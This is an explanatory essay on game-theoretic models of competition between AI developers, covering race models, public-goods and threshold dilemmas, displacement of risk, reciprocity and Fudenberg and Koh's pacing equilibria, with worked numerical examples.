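In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each of n teams choose any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), instead of all or nothing. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

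A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the LessWrong example, the payoffs are 10 for a team's own success, −10 for a rival's success and −90 for a disaster. A rival's success is therefore four-fifths of the way from disaster to the team's own success, so e is 0.2.

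In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ / (en)

and if this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety is therefore higher when ability matters more than haste, and lower when there are more teams or more hostility between them.

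Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own ability and for those that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means that the gap between the highest and lowest possible ability counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
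|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

The percentages are the risk of disaster. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 lowers the risk in every case where it was above zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but at low enmity and with private knowledge, five teams are slightly safer than two. In that case, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

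Knowledge of the teams' abilities is dangerous because a team that knows its position can work out what it would gain by taking fewer precautions. When every team's ability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. It can be safe if it is far ahead, but it takes almost no precautions if a rival is close behind.

Inspections may still help rivals to trust one another, because knowing whether a rival has kept an agreement differs from knowing how capable it is. The teams in this model have no agreement to keep, so information can only help them compete. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy about abilities may make agreements harder to reach. An inspector could avoid much of this conflict between secrecy and agreement by confirming that a developer had completed its safety tests without revealing how far its research had advanced.

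### Racing towards a loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion from the same fact, that a catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike. In his model, two players each wait for the right moment to deploy an artificial general intelligence worth V. Deploying costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is not, both players lose D, which in Tan's notation is a positive number. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

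- deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player prefers to deploy first whenever V > I/π, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose deployment costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. A player would rather deploy than let its rival do so once the system is worth more than 10, but the expected payoff from deploying is negative until the system is worth 35. Tan calls the range between those values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a catastrophe would cost each player 200, the region stretches from 10 to 60. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, without raising the value at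 which they start to deploy.

This is consistent with the LessWrong model, because Tan compares deploying with letting a rival deploy and leaves out the case in which neither deploys. At a value of 20, a player expects −12 if it deploys and −20 if it lets its rival deploy. If both waited, each would get 0, so a player that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, as in a stag hunt. Tan says his model begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He therefore describes the equilibrium in which both sides race and explains why they would keep racing even if the danger were greater.

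The size of the catastrophe also cancels out only in the choice of who deploys. For a player that will deploy anyway, raising the chance of safety by one percentage point is worth 1% of V + D. In the example, that is 1.2 when the system is worth 20, and the benefit grows with the size of the catastrophe. A player in the suicide region therefore has a strong reason to adopt any safeguards that don't slow it down.

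Players who believe their own system is safer than their rival's can make the race worse. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. It then expects to lose 30 if the rival deploys and 20 if it deploys first, so deploying first is better even if the system is worth nothing. If both players believe their own system is safer, both have this incentive, though at least one of them is wrong. Tan calls the extra incentive a saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most may be in the greatest hurry to build it.

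Tan proposes two ways to shrink the region. A developer could post collateral that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. Eliminating the region with collateral would require posting twice D, which he admits nobody could do if D is the loss from global ruin. Eliminating it by sharing the prize would require giving the loser about 42% in the example.

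### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued against the arms-race analogy for several years. In a 2023 essay for Time, she points out that one side can always hope to win an ordinary arms race, but the AI may win this one. Her analogy is a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob, who might go first.

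She adds that the best move depends on several facts the analogy leaves out, such as how much safety a slower pace buys, how much one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. The payoffs may also differ between people. Most of the public has little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the two companies' researchers and investors may care a lot.

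AI companies are plainly racing, but Grace argues in *ai as a trojan horse race* (2026) that this doesn't show racing is in their interest. Several cities might compete to drag the largest wooden horse through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify putting other people at risk and not seeking an agreement, and both justifications require racing to be the best selfish move.

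If AI development is not a prisoner's dilemma, coordination may be much easier than people suppose. Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people usually imagine coordination as cooperating in that game, with every party constantly tempted to cheat. Grace's counterexample is eating sand, which nearly everyone in the world avoids without a treaty because they know it is a bad idea.

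A developer that is optimistic about the risk can accept all of this and still face a prisoner's dilemma. In the LessWrong model with the nine-to-one ratio, a developer that sees a 2% chance of catastrophe expects 8 from building alone and 0 from a joint pause. It agrees with Grace that racing would be foolish if the danger were large, but doesn't think it is. In a survey described in Grace's Time essay, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The rest gave a lower chance, so researchers who agreed on the nine-to-one ratio could still fall on both sides of the boundary.

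People also disagree about the ratio. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, since the winner could use the resources of a large part of the universe. The commenter added that a superintelligence built soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If the stakes are equal, the boundary is 50%, as Ash supposed. The post says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that a pause is feasible by the companies' own judgment. That conclusion also requires the leaders to think catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and the post does not show that they do.

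One optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose a developer that puts the risk at 5% faces one that puts it at 20%. The optimist builds regardless of what the other does. If only the first system adds risk, the worried developer does better to build too, since its expected payoff is −18 if it races and −26 if it stands aside. If every system adds risk, it does better to stand aside. So whether worried developers should join a race that others have started depends on whether a second system adds risk, which the two sides of this debate seldom argue about.

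### Who pays for research that everyone can use

Shareable safety research creates a different game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which only one developer needs to pay and each would rather another did. In the five-developer example, a published method that halves everyone's risk is worth $2.35 billion to each developer. If the method costs $1 billion, a developer that funds it alone gains $1.35 billion after the cost, and each of the others gains the full $2.35 billion.

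Not paying is no longer dominant, because a developer that knows nobody else will fund the research does better by funding it. There are five equilibria in which one developer pays and the others do not, but the developers are identical, so the game does not determine which one pays.

If they can't settle the matter between them, the natural equilibrium is one in which each pays with the same probability. Let q be the probability that a developer abstains. Paying saves the research only if the other four all abstain, which happens with probability q⁴, so a developer is indifferent when

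2.35 × q⁴ = 1

This gives q = 0.81. The probability that all five abstain is q⁵, or about 34%, and the probability that two or more fund the same work is about 25%. These probabilities can represent each company's uncertainty about the others, even though companies don't set their research budgets at random.

Adding developers who could pay for the research raises the chance that nobody does. If the benefit to each developer stays at $2.35 billion, that chance is 18% with two developers, 34% with five and 39% with ten. Larger stakes lower it. For five companies worth $1.25 trillion each, the research would be worth about $59 billion to each, and the chance that nobody paid would be about 0.6%.

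Differences between the companies can also end the standoff. A developer with a stake below $21 billion would lose by funding the research alone, so if four developers are below that threshold and the fifth is above it, the fifth knows that the research won't happen unless it pays. A developer can also end the standoff by publicly committing to the project, so that the others don't need to fund it, or by publicly closing its safety research team, which leaves the work to them, much as a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver to swerve.

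All this assumes that rivals will use the method once it is published. If only two of the other four adopted it, the shared risk would fall by 2.80 points, which is worth $1.40 billion to the funder. A lone funder would still gain by paying for the research, but each developer would be more inclined to wait for another to pay, and the chance that nobody paid would rise to about 66%.

### Known and unknown thresholds

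Some joint efforts fail completely unless the contributions reach a certain total. Experimenters have studied this kind of problem mainly with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, everyone faced the same chance of losing all their remaining money.

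| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Expected earnings if everyone gives €20 | Expected earnings if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The last two columns show that the groups in the bottom row did nothing foolish. At a 10% risk, even a group that cooperated fully would have done better to keep its money, and at 50% it would have gained nothing on average by paying to reach the target. Only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear common interest in reaching the target, and half of them missed it. They collected about €118 on average, so many of the failures were narrow.

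Those students knew the exact threshold their group had to reach. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know it. The experiment used 40 groups of ten students, who could discuss targets and make non-binding pledges. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten members. If the group fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15.

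In one treatment, the threshold was 150 chips. In another, it could be anything from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The other two treatments used the same thresholds but made the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, groups typically gave too little to reach even the lowest possible threshold.

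The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who holds back one €1 chip saves €1 and loses €15.05. Nobody wants to cause the failure, so meeting the target is an equilibrium. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, which makes the game a stag hunt, but students can coordinate on a known target.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who gives the chip. With the usual 5 cents, the student gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1, while the ten students together gain €2. Each student therefore does best by giving nothing, even though the group would do best if everyone gave everything. The only equilibrium is for nobody to give, so uncertainty about the threshold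 has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about thresholds had the opposite effect in Kagan's argument about chickens, giving each shopper a reason to act. Kagan's shoppers count all the harm their purchases might cause, whereas the students in the experiment mostly had reason to count only their own losses. A student who cared equally about everyone in the group would pay €1 to bring the group €2.

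Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, varied the uncertainty about the threshold, again with groups of ten. By the same arithmetic, a €1 chip repays its owner only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. A range of 145 to 155 meets this condition, but 140 to 160 is too wide. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow enough and almost never did when it was wider. Better knowledge of the danger therefore helped only when it narrowed the range to less than about 16 chips.

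AI developers could face either situation. Repairing the shared flaw lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, so if each of the five developers has a stake of $200 billion, the repair is worth $2 billion to each. If everyone knows that the repair takes five payments of $1 billion, the game is a stag hunt, and a developer should pay if it is more than 50% confident that all the others will. If the others decide independently, that confidence requires each of them to be about 84% likely to pay. If instead nobody knows how many payments the repair takes, and every number from one to five is equally likely, each $1 billion payment adds a 20% chance of success. That is worth $0.4 billion to the developer that pays and $2 billion to all five together, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

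The second case is closer to the present state of AI safety, since nobody knows how much work would be enough to control a very capable system. An agreed standard, such as a list of tests that every model must pass before release, could give companies a known target again. But it would not reduce uncertainty about the danger, and a group that met the standard might still be below the true threshold.

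These experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. The students were anonymous and could lose only the small sums that the experimenters had given them. Companies have years to watch one another, lawyers to write contracts, and managers who answer to shareholders. They also differ in size and disagree about the risk, while the students had no reason to disagree because the experimenters told them the odds. Five companies could well do better than ten strangers at reaching a known target, but it is less clear that they would do better at an unknown one, because a company that watches its profits carefully has more reason to notice that its contribution costs it more than it gets back.

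## How rivals' choices depend on one developer's choice

Most of the calculations so far have held rivals' choices fixed while one developer decides. But rivals may react to its safeguards by taking more risks (displacement) or by adopting safeguards of their own. Similar developers may also make the same choice without influencing each other, in which case one developer's decision is evidence of what the others are deciding.

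### How much displacement cancels the benefit

In the five-developer example, one developer's safeguards reduce its own risk from 2% to 1%. Suppose they also lead each of the four rivals to take more risks, so that each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe becomes p. The probability that nobody causes one is then 0.99 × (1 − p)⁴. Without the safeguards, it was 0.98⁵. The two are equal when

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.98⁵ / 0.99 = 0.9131

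which gives p = 2.25%. If each rival's risk rises above that, the safeguards increase the shared risk. The developer has removed one percentage point from its own risk, and four rises of a quarter of a point put it back.

| Each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe | Shared risk | Effect on society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no displacement) | 8.69% | Falls by $92 billion |
| 2.1% | 9.06% | Falls by $55 billion |
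| 2.25% | 9.61% | Almost none |
| 2.5% | 10.53% | Rises by $93 billion |

If only one rival reacts, its risk would have to rise to about 3% to cancel the benefit. So a developer that cites displacement as a reason not to invest is claiming either that the risk from every rival would rise by about an eighth, or that the risk from one rival would rise by about half.

### Customers, staff, investment and pace

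One developer's choice affects its rivals most obviously through customers. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But losing customers does not by itself make safeguards backfire if the rivals are no more dangerous per customer than the developer was before it added the safeguards.

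Suppose each company's risk is proportional to how much people use its systems. If a tenth of the careful developer's customers leave and spread evenly over the four rivals, its own risk falls to 0.9% and each rival's rises to 2.05%. The shared risk is then 8.78%, well below the original 9.61%. Even if every customer left, each rival's risk would be 2.5% and the shared risk would be 9.63%, almost the same as the original. But if the customers all moved to a rival twice as dangerous per customer as the others, losing about a third of them would cancel the benefit.

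The assumption that risk grows with use fits misuse better than accidents during the training of a new model. If customers choose suppliers partly for reliability, safeguards that also prevent the costly chatbot errors in Tsoy's model could bring them to the careful developer, which would reduce its rivals' risk as well as its own.

A company that slows down for safety could also lose or gain staff. Engineers who leave because of the slowdown take their skills to a faster company, but a good safety record may attract others. If the most careful people all gather in one company, its rivals may become less careful. Investors who prefer a faster company give it more money for computing power, which could increase the risk it creates even if it gained no customers.

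A rival's pace is harder to predict, because the rival could relax or try to take the lead when a competitor slows down. Gan calculates this response for three competing labs, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, which a catastrophe at any lab would destroy. In the baseline, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one lab restrains itself.

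| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs adopted the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Both rivals slow down slightly in every row, so there is no displacement. But one lab's restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. These inputs are illustrative, and different prizes can make the rivals speed up instead.

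When one lab slows a little, each rival's chance of winning rises. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But its odds also become more sensitive to its speed, because a small lead matters more in a close contest than in one it will probably lose. If all labs start at equal speeds and one slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. This threshold is three times for three labs and 15 times for five. A small act of restraint could therefore make rivals speed up in a market with several strong companies.

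Shareable safety research can also cause displacement. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive for everyone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. But the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. This reduces the expected benefit of sharing safety research but doesn't justify withholding it, since the research still makes everyone safer.

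### When rivals cut corners

A rival's reaction also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster, s, are

s = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

where A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses d if there is one.

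These payoffs can show how a rival reacts when a careful developer moves computing power from performance to safety. Suppose there are two developers with independent risks, and the rival has a fixed amount of computing power. Extra safety protects the rival's chance of the prize, q, and spares it the loss d, so its value is proportional to q + d. Extra performance is worth most to the rival when the race is close. Its effect on the rival's chance of winning is

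P / (P + R)²

where P is the careful developer's performance and R is the rival's.

Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (d = 9), and the careful developer starts with twice the rival's performance but falls back until they are level. Extra performance becomes 12.5% more valuable to the rival, while extra safety becomes only about 2% more valuable, so the rival moves computing power out of safety. If the two instead start level and the careful developer falls to half the rival's performance, extra performance becomes 11% less valuable to the rival and extra safety about 2% more valuable, so the rival becomes more careful.

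The rival is most tempted to cut corners when P/R = √((1 + d)/d). With d = 9, this peak comes when the careful developer is about 5% ahead. With d = 1, meaning a disaster is as bad as winning is good, it comes when the careful developer is 41% ahead. A leader that gives up a comfortable margin to invest in safety may therefore increase its rival's temptation to cut corners, while a developer that is level or behind can invest in safety without this effect.

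Jensen and colleagues vary the price of computing power and find that helping a careful company can also make its rival less careful. When one of two developers is more worried about a disaster, cheaper computing power for that developer can make the other cut corners to keep up. For many values of the inputs, total risk is lower if the less worried developer gets the discount, because it is then under less pressure to cut corners and the more worried one will not sacrifice as much safety to compete. They checked these results numerically for selected values and did not prove them in general. Still, a company that raises money to stay ahead "for the sake of safety" should consider how its lead affects its rivals' precautions.

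What rivals know about each other also matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states that trade safety for performance. Their model extends that of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

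States generally take more risks in more decisive races, because cutting corners gains them more. If they learn one another's abilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are safer when abilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead in ability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives the leader a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.09 gives it a level of 0.1. The trailing state chooses a tenth of the leader's level in both cases.

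A rival's belief about the gap can matter more than the gap itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasting in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This case is evidence that fear of being behind makes a country hurry, but it is weaker evidence that such fear makes a country neglect precautions.

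The same paper also considers races in which the loser's safety choices affect the danger. Each state then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. When neither state knows its own ability and enmity is 0.9, the safety level is 45% lower if both states' choices count equally than if only the winner's choice counts. The result is relevant to AI companies because trailing companies' systems can also cause harm.

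Theories differ on how a competitor that is behind will behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, predicts that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. If companies behave like these players, a leader that slows down could make its rivals safer by letting them catch up, but it would be more tempted to develop unsafely itself if they overtook it.

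### Imitation and reciprocity

Players in the race experiment also responded to their opponent's previous choice. If rivals respond to a developer's safety investment by investing too, the developer can gain from investing first, even when investing would be a mistake if rivals' choices were fixed.

In the five-developer example, a developer with a private stake of $50 billion loses $0.54 billion if it pays for safeguards and nobody follows. If its payment causes all four rivals to pay, it gains $1.35 billion. Let q be the probability that it causes this, and suppose that otherwise nobody follows. Paying is worthwhile when

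1.35q > 0.54(1 − q)

or when q is above about 28%. The developer doesn't need to care about the public at all for this to hold.

The developer that pays first can come out ahead even if only some rivals follow. Each additional follower is worth a little under half a billion dollars to it, so it loses $0.07 billion with one follower and gains $0.40 billion with two. If the rivals decide independently, it breaks even on average when each has about a 29% chance of following.

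These figures count only rivals that would not have paid otherwise. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new law will make all four rivals pay, regardless of what the developer does. The developer's own payment did not create that 60% chance, and the developer could save $0.52 billion by waiting. Rivals are more likely to follow a developer that pays if they learn from it that the safeguards are cheaper than they thought, or if it gives customers and regulators a standard to demand from everyone. They are less likely to follow if they can sell more by not paying.

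When developers face the same decision again and again, they can also deter cheating with a threat, as the two countries do in RAND's repeated race. Suppose all five decide every year whether to spend $1 billion on safeguards, with the same costs and risks each time. Each pays as long as everyone paid the year before, and all stop permanently if anyone fails to pay. A developer that cheats saves $0.52 billion in the first year but then loses $1.35 billion in every later year, compared with continued cooperation. If it values each year at δ times the year before, it has no reason to cheat when

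δ × 1.35 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.52

which means that δ must be at least about 28%. Most companies value next year's money far more highly than that.

Detection may take longer than a year, though. If the others need four years to notice, the developer that cheats saves $0.52 billion in each of those years, and δ has to be at least about 73%. The arrangement also depends on the developers not knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, nobody would have a reason to pay in that round, so nobody could lose future cooperation by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A company that expects to win the race next year may behave as if the last round has arrived.

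Permanently ending cooperation is a dangerous punishment when developers share the risk, because a company that retaliates against an unsafe rival by removing its own safeguards raises the risk to itself and everyone else. A milder response, such as resuming safety investment once the rival does so, causes less harm if someone has made an honest mistake, but it weakens the deterrent against cheating.

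### Similar developers, similar choices

Suppose five developers each decide once, in secret and at the same moment, whether to invest in safety. None can influence another, so imitation and punishment are impossible. But if they have similar staff, information and goals, they may well make the same choice.

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players in this position should cooperate, an idea he called superrationality. If all the players are equally rational and face the same problem, the correct answer must be the same for each of them, so they will all cooperate or all refuse. Everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all refuse, so a player who understands this cooperates. The argument requires each player to believe that the others reason this way too, and it gives no reason to cooperate with someone who will refuse regardless.

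David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) connects this reasoning to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person can take or leave a transparent box containing $1,000. She will also receive $1 million if a reliable predictor has forecast that she would leave the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 cannot change the forecast, but usually only those who leave it get the million.

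In Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, two people are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other declines the $1,000. Lewis argues that each of them faces Newcomb's problem. One way to predict someone's choice is to watch a replica of her in the same situation. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, and it makes no difference whether anyone uses that person's choice to make a forecast.

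Declining can be better even if the other player is a poor replica of me. Let A be the probability that the other player chooses as I do if I take the $1,000, and B the probability that they do if I decline it. Declining has an expected value of B × $1 million, and taking has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − A) × $1 million. By this calculation, declining is better when A + B is more than 1.001, which means that the average of the two probabilities exceeds 50.05%, so the other player's choice only has to be slightly better evidence than a coin toss.

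AI developers would need a much stronger correlation than in Lewis's example. Suppose the other four either all pay for safeguards or all refuse, and are equally likely to match the developer's choice whether or not it pays. On a stake of $50 billion, paying has the higher expected value only if they match it at least 64% of the time. The requirement is higher because the safeguards cost a sizeable fraction of what the developer would gain from its rivals' cooperation, whereas Lewis's $1,000 is tiny compared with $1 million.

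This way of calculating belongs to evidential decision theory, which Lewis rejected. He would take the $1,000 however similar the two players were, because he cannot affect the other's choice and will be $1,000 richer whatever the other does. A causal decision theorist would likewise treat a high correlation only as evidence of what the developer's rivals are probably doing, and would tell the developer not to pay, because refusing saves it over half a billion dollars whatever they do.

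John Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis underestimated the force of his own comparison. In Leslie's example, a person has an exact double in another part of the universe who is bound to do whatever the person does. If the person wants a bird killed there, throwing a stone here guarantees it. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the result. He admits that it is not true causation but considers it just as good for getting things done. His argument depends on a perfect double, which companies do not have.

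Schmidt-Petri accepts that two players who each maximise their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike, but this does not establish that they will cooperate, since they would also behave alike if both refused. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* argues that the causal theorist's answer is right for a game played once and the cooperative answer is right for a game repeated indefinitely. By both schools' reasoning, repetition makes cooperation worthwhile because a player's choice can then influence what the other does next.

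To rely on correlation, a company would need evidence that its rivals' choices match its own even after accounting for everything it already knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. They may have copied one another, or responded separately to the same governments, customers and scientific results. If a company already knows about those shared influences, its own final decision may tell it little more about what its rivals will choose.

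Better evidence would come from decisions that companies made at about the same time without knowing each other's choices. Researchers could look for cases in which one company's choice changed for an internal reason, such as an argument among its senior staff, and check whether its rivals had independently made the same choice. They would then compare how often rivals invested in safety when the company did with how often they invested when it refused. If the figures were 70% and 50%, the difference would be 20 percentage points, less than the roughly 28 the example requires. A few companies making a few major decisions may never provide enough cases to measure such a difference.

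An impartial developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it would invest in safety regardless of what its rivals did. Correlation between developers' choices matters most to a developer that counts mainly its own losses and would otherwise refuse to invest.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. In its model, the companies can continuously watch and respond to each other. In Gan's model, each lab instead chooses one research share for the whole period, so nobody can punish a lab that breaks a promise to slow down.

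Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total past progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that people can handle safely, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster can occur at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

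Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i and A_j are the two firms' capabilities. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β. Two firms that advance together therefore both earn more, but each gains less than it would by advancing alone.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance at the same speed as safety. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader may pause to let safety or its rival draw level. Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold as bad as it is under the actual risk.

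Suppose a firm at full speed increases its own profit by 20% a year (α = 0.2) and reduces its rival's by 10% (β = 0.1), and safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5).

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not always racing |

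If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% a year. Both prefer to race when the hazard is below this rate. If a leader speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same, the leader's profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, or 10% a year. When the hazard is above this second rate, a leader has a reason to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

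Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If both then pace, the danger is permanently removed. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe period, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That is only about 1.5% lower, so in this example even a modest chance of persuading the rival to pace could justify slowing down.

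In the model, the possibility of a unilateral pause also limits how dangerous any equilibrium can be. When two firms are level at the threshold, either can guarantee itself at least the payoff from a joint race by racing. At an earlier moment, one firm could pause and leave the other to decide how far to push ahead. The firm in front would also lose everything in a disaster, so it has a reason to wait for safety, and its caution protects the firm that paused. Pausing can therefore guarantee a firm a higher payoff than racing does. At a still earlier moment, the other firm can pause and rely on this higher guarantee, and repeating the argument raises it further.

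No equilibrium can give a firm less than it can guarantee for itself. A very dangerous path would give a firm less than that, so it can't be an equilibrium, and this limits the probability of disaster by any given date. The result holds only if safety advances at more than half the maximum speed, firms discount future profits at a rate above α, and the rival knows the danger. A rival that thought the hazard was zero would keep racing while the other firm paused.

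#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them. In another version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system after a delay, and the system brings neither profit nor danger before then. A firm that promises to pace can race in secret during the delay. If the delay is one year and a pacing firm advances at half speed, the racing firm can build a lead worth six months of full-speed progress before its rival responds.

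When the hazard is between the two limits, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. Suppose the rates are as in the example, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The longest delay at which pacing is possible is then about ten months at a hazard of 6% a year, 2.7 years at 7.5%, and six years at 9%. Above 10%, pacing is possible with any delay, because secret racing is too dangerous to be profitable. Below 5%, pacing is impossible even with complete openness. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

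Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator based at the company. Openness helps in their model because firms can respond to cheating, whereas the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose only once.

#### What fixed safety progress leaves out

The firms in this model cannot change how fast the safety threshold moves, either by paying for safeguards or by funding research. The results therefore concern only delay, and cannot show whether a developer should buy safeguards when its rival refuses.

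Faster safety progress would make pacing easier. In the example, only racing is possible at a constant hazard of 4% a year. If research raised the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.7, the two limits would fall to 3% and 6%, and pacing would become possible. A developer that funded such research could change its rival's behaviour without having to persuade it. But both firms would benefit from the research, so each might leave the other to pay for it.

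A pause could also change how quickly safety research progresses. If safety researchers need the most capable AI systems to make progress, a pause could slow them down and would then achieve less than the model implies. It would achieve more if racing companies take staff and computing power away from safety work.

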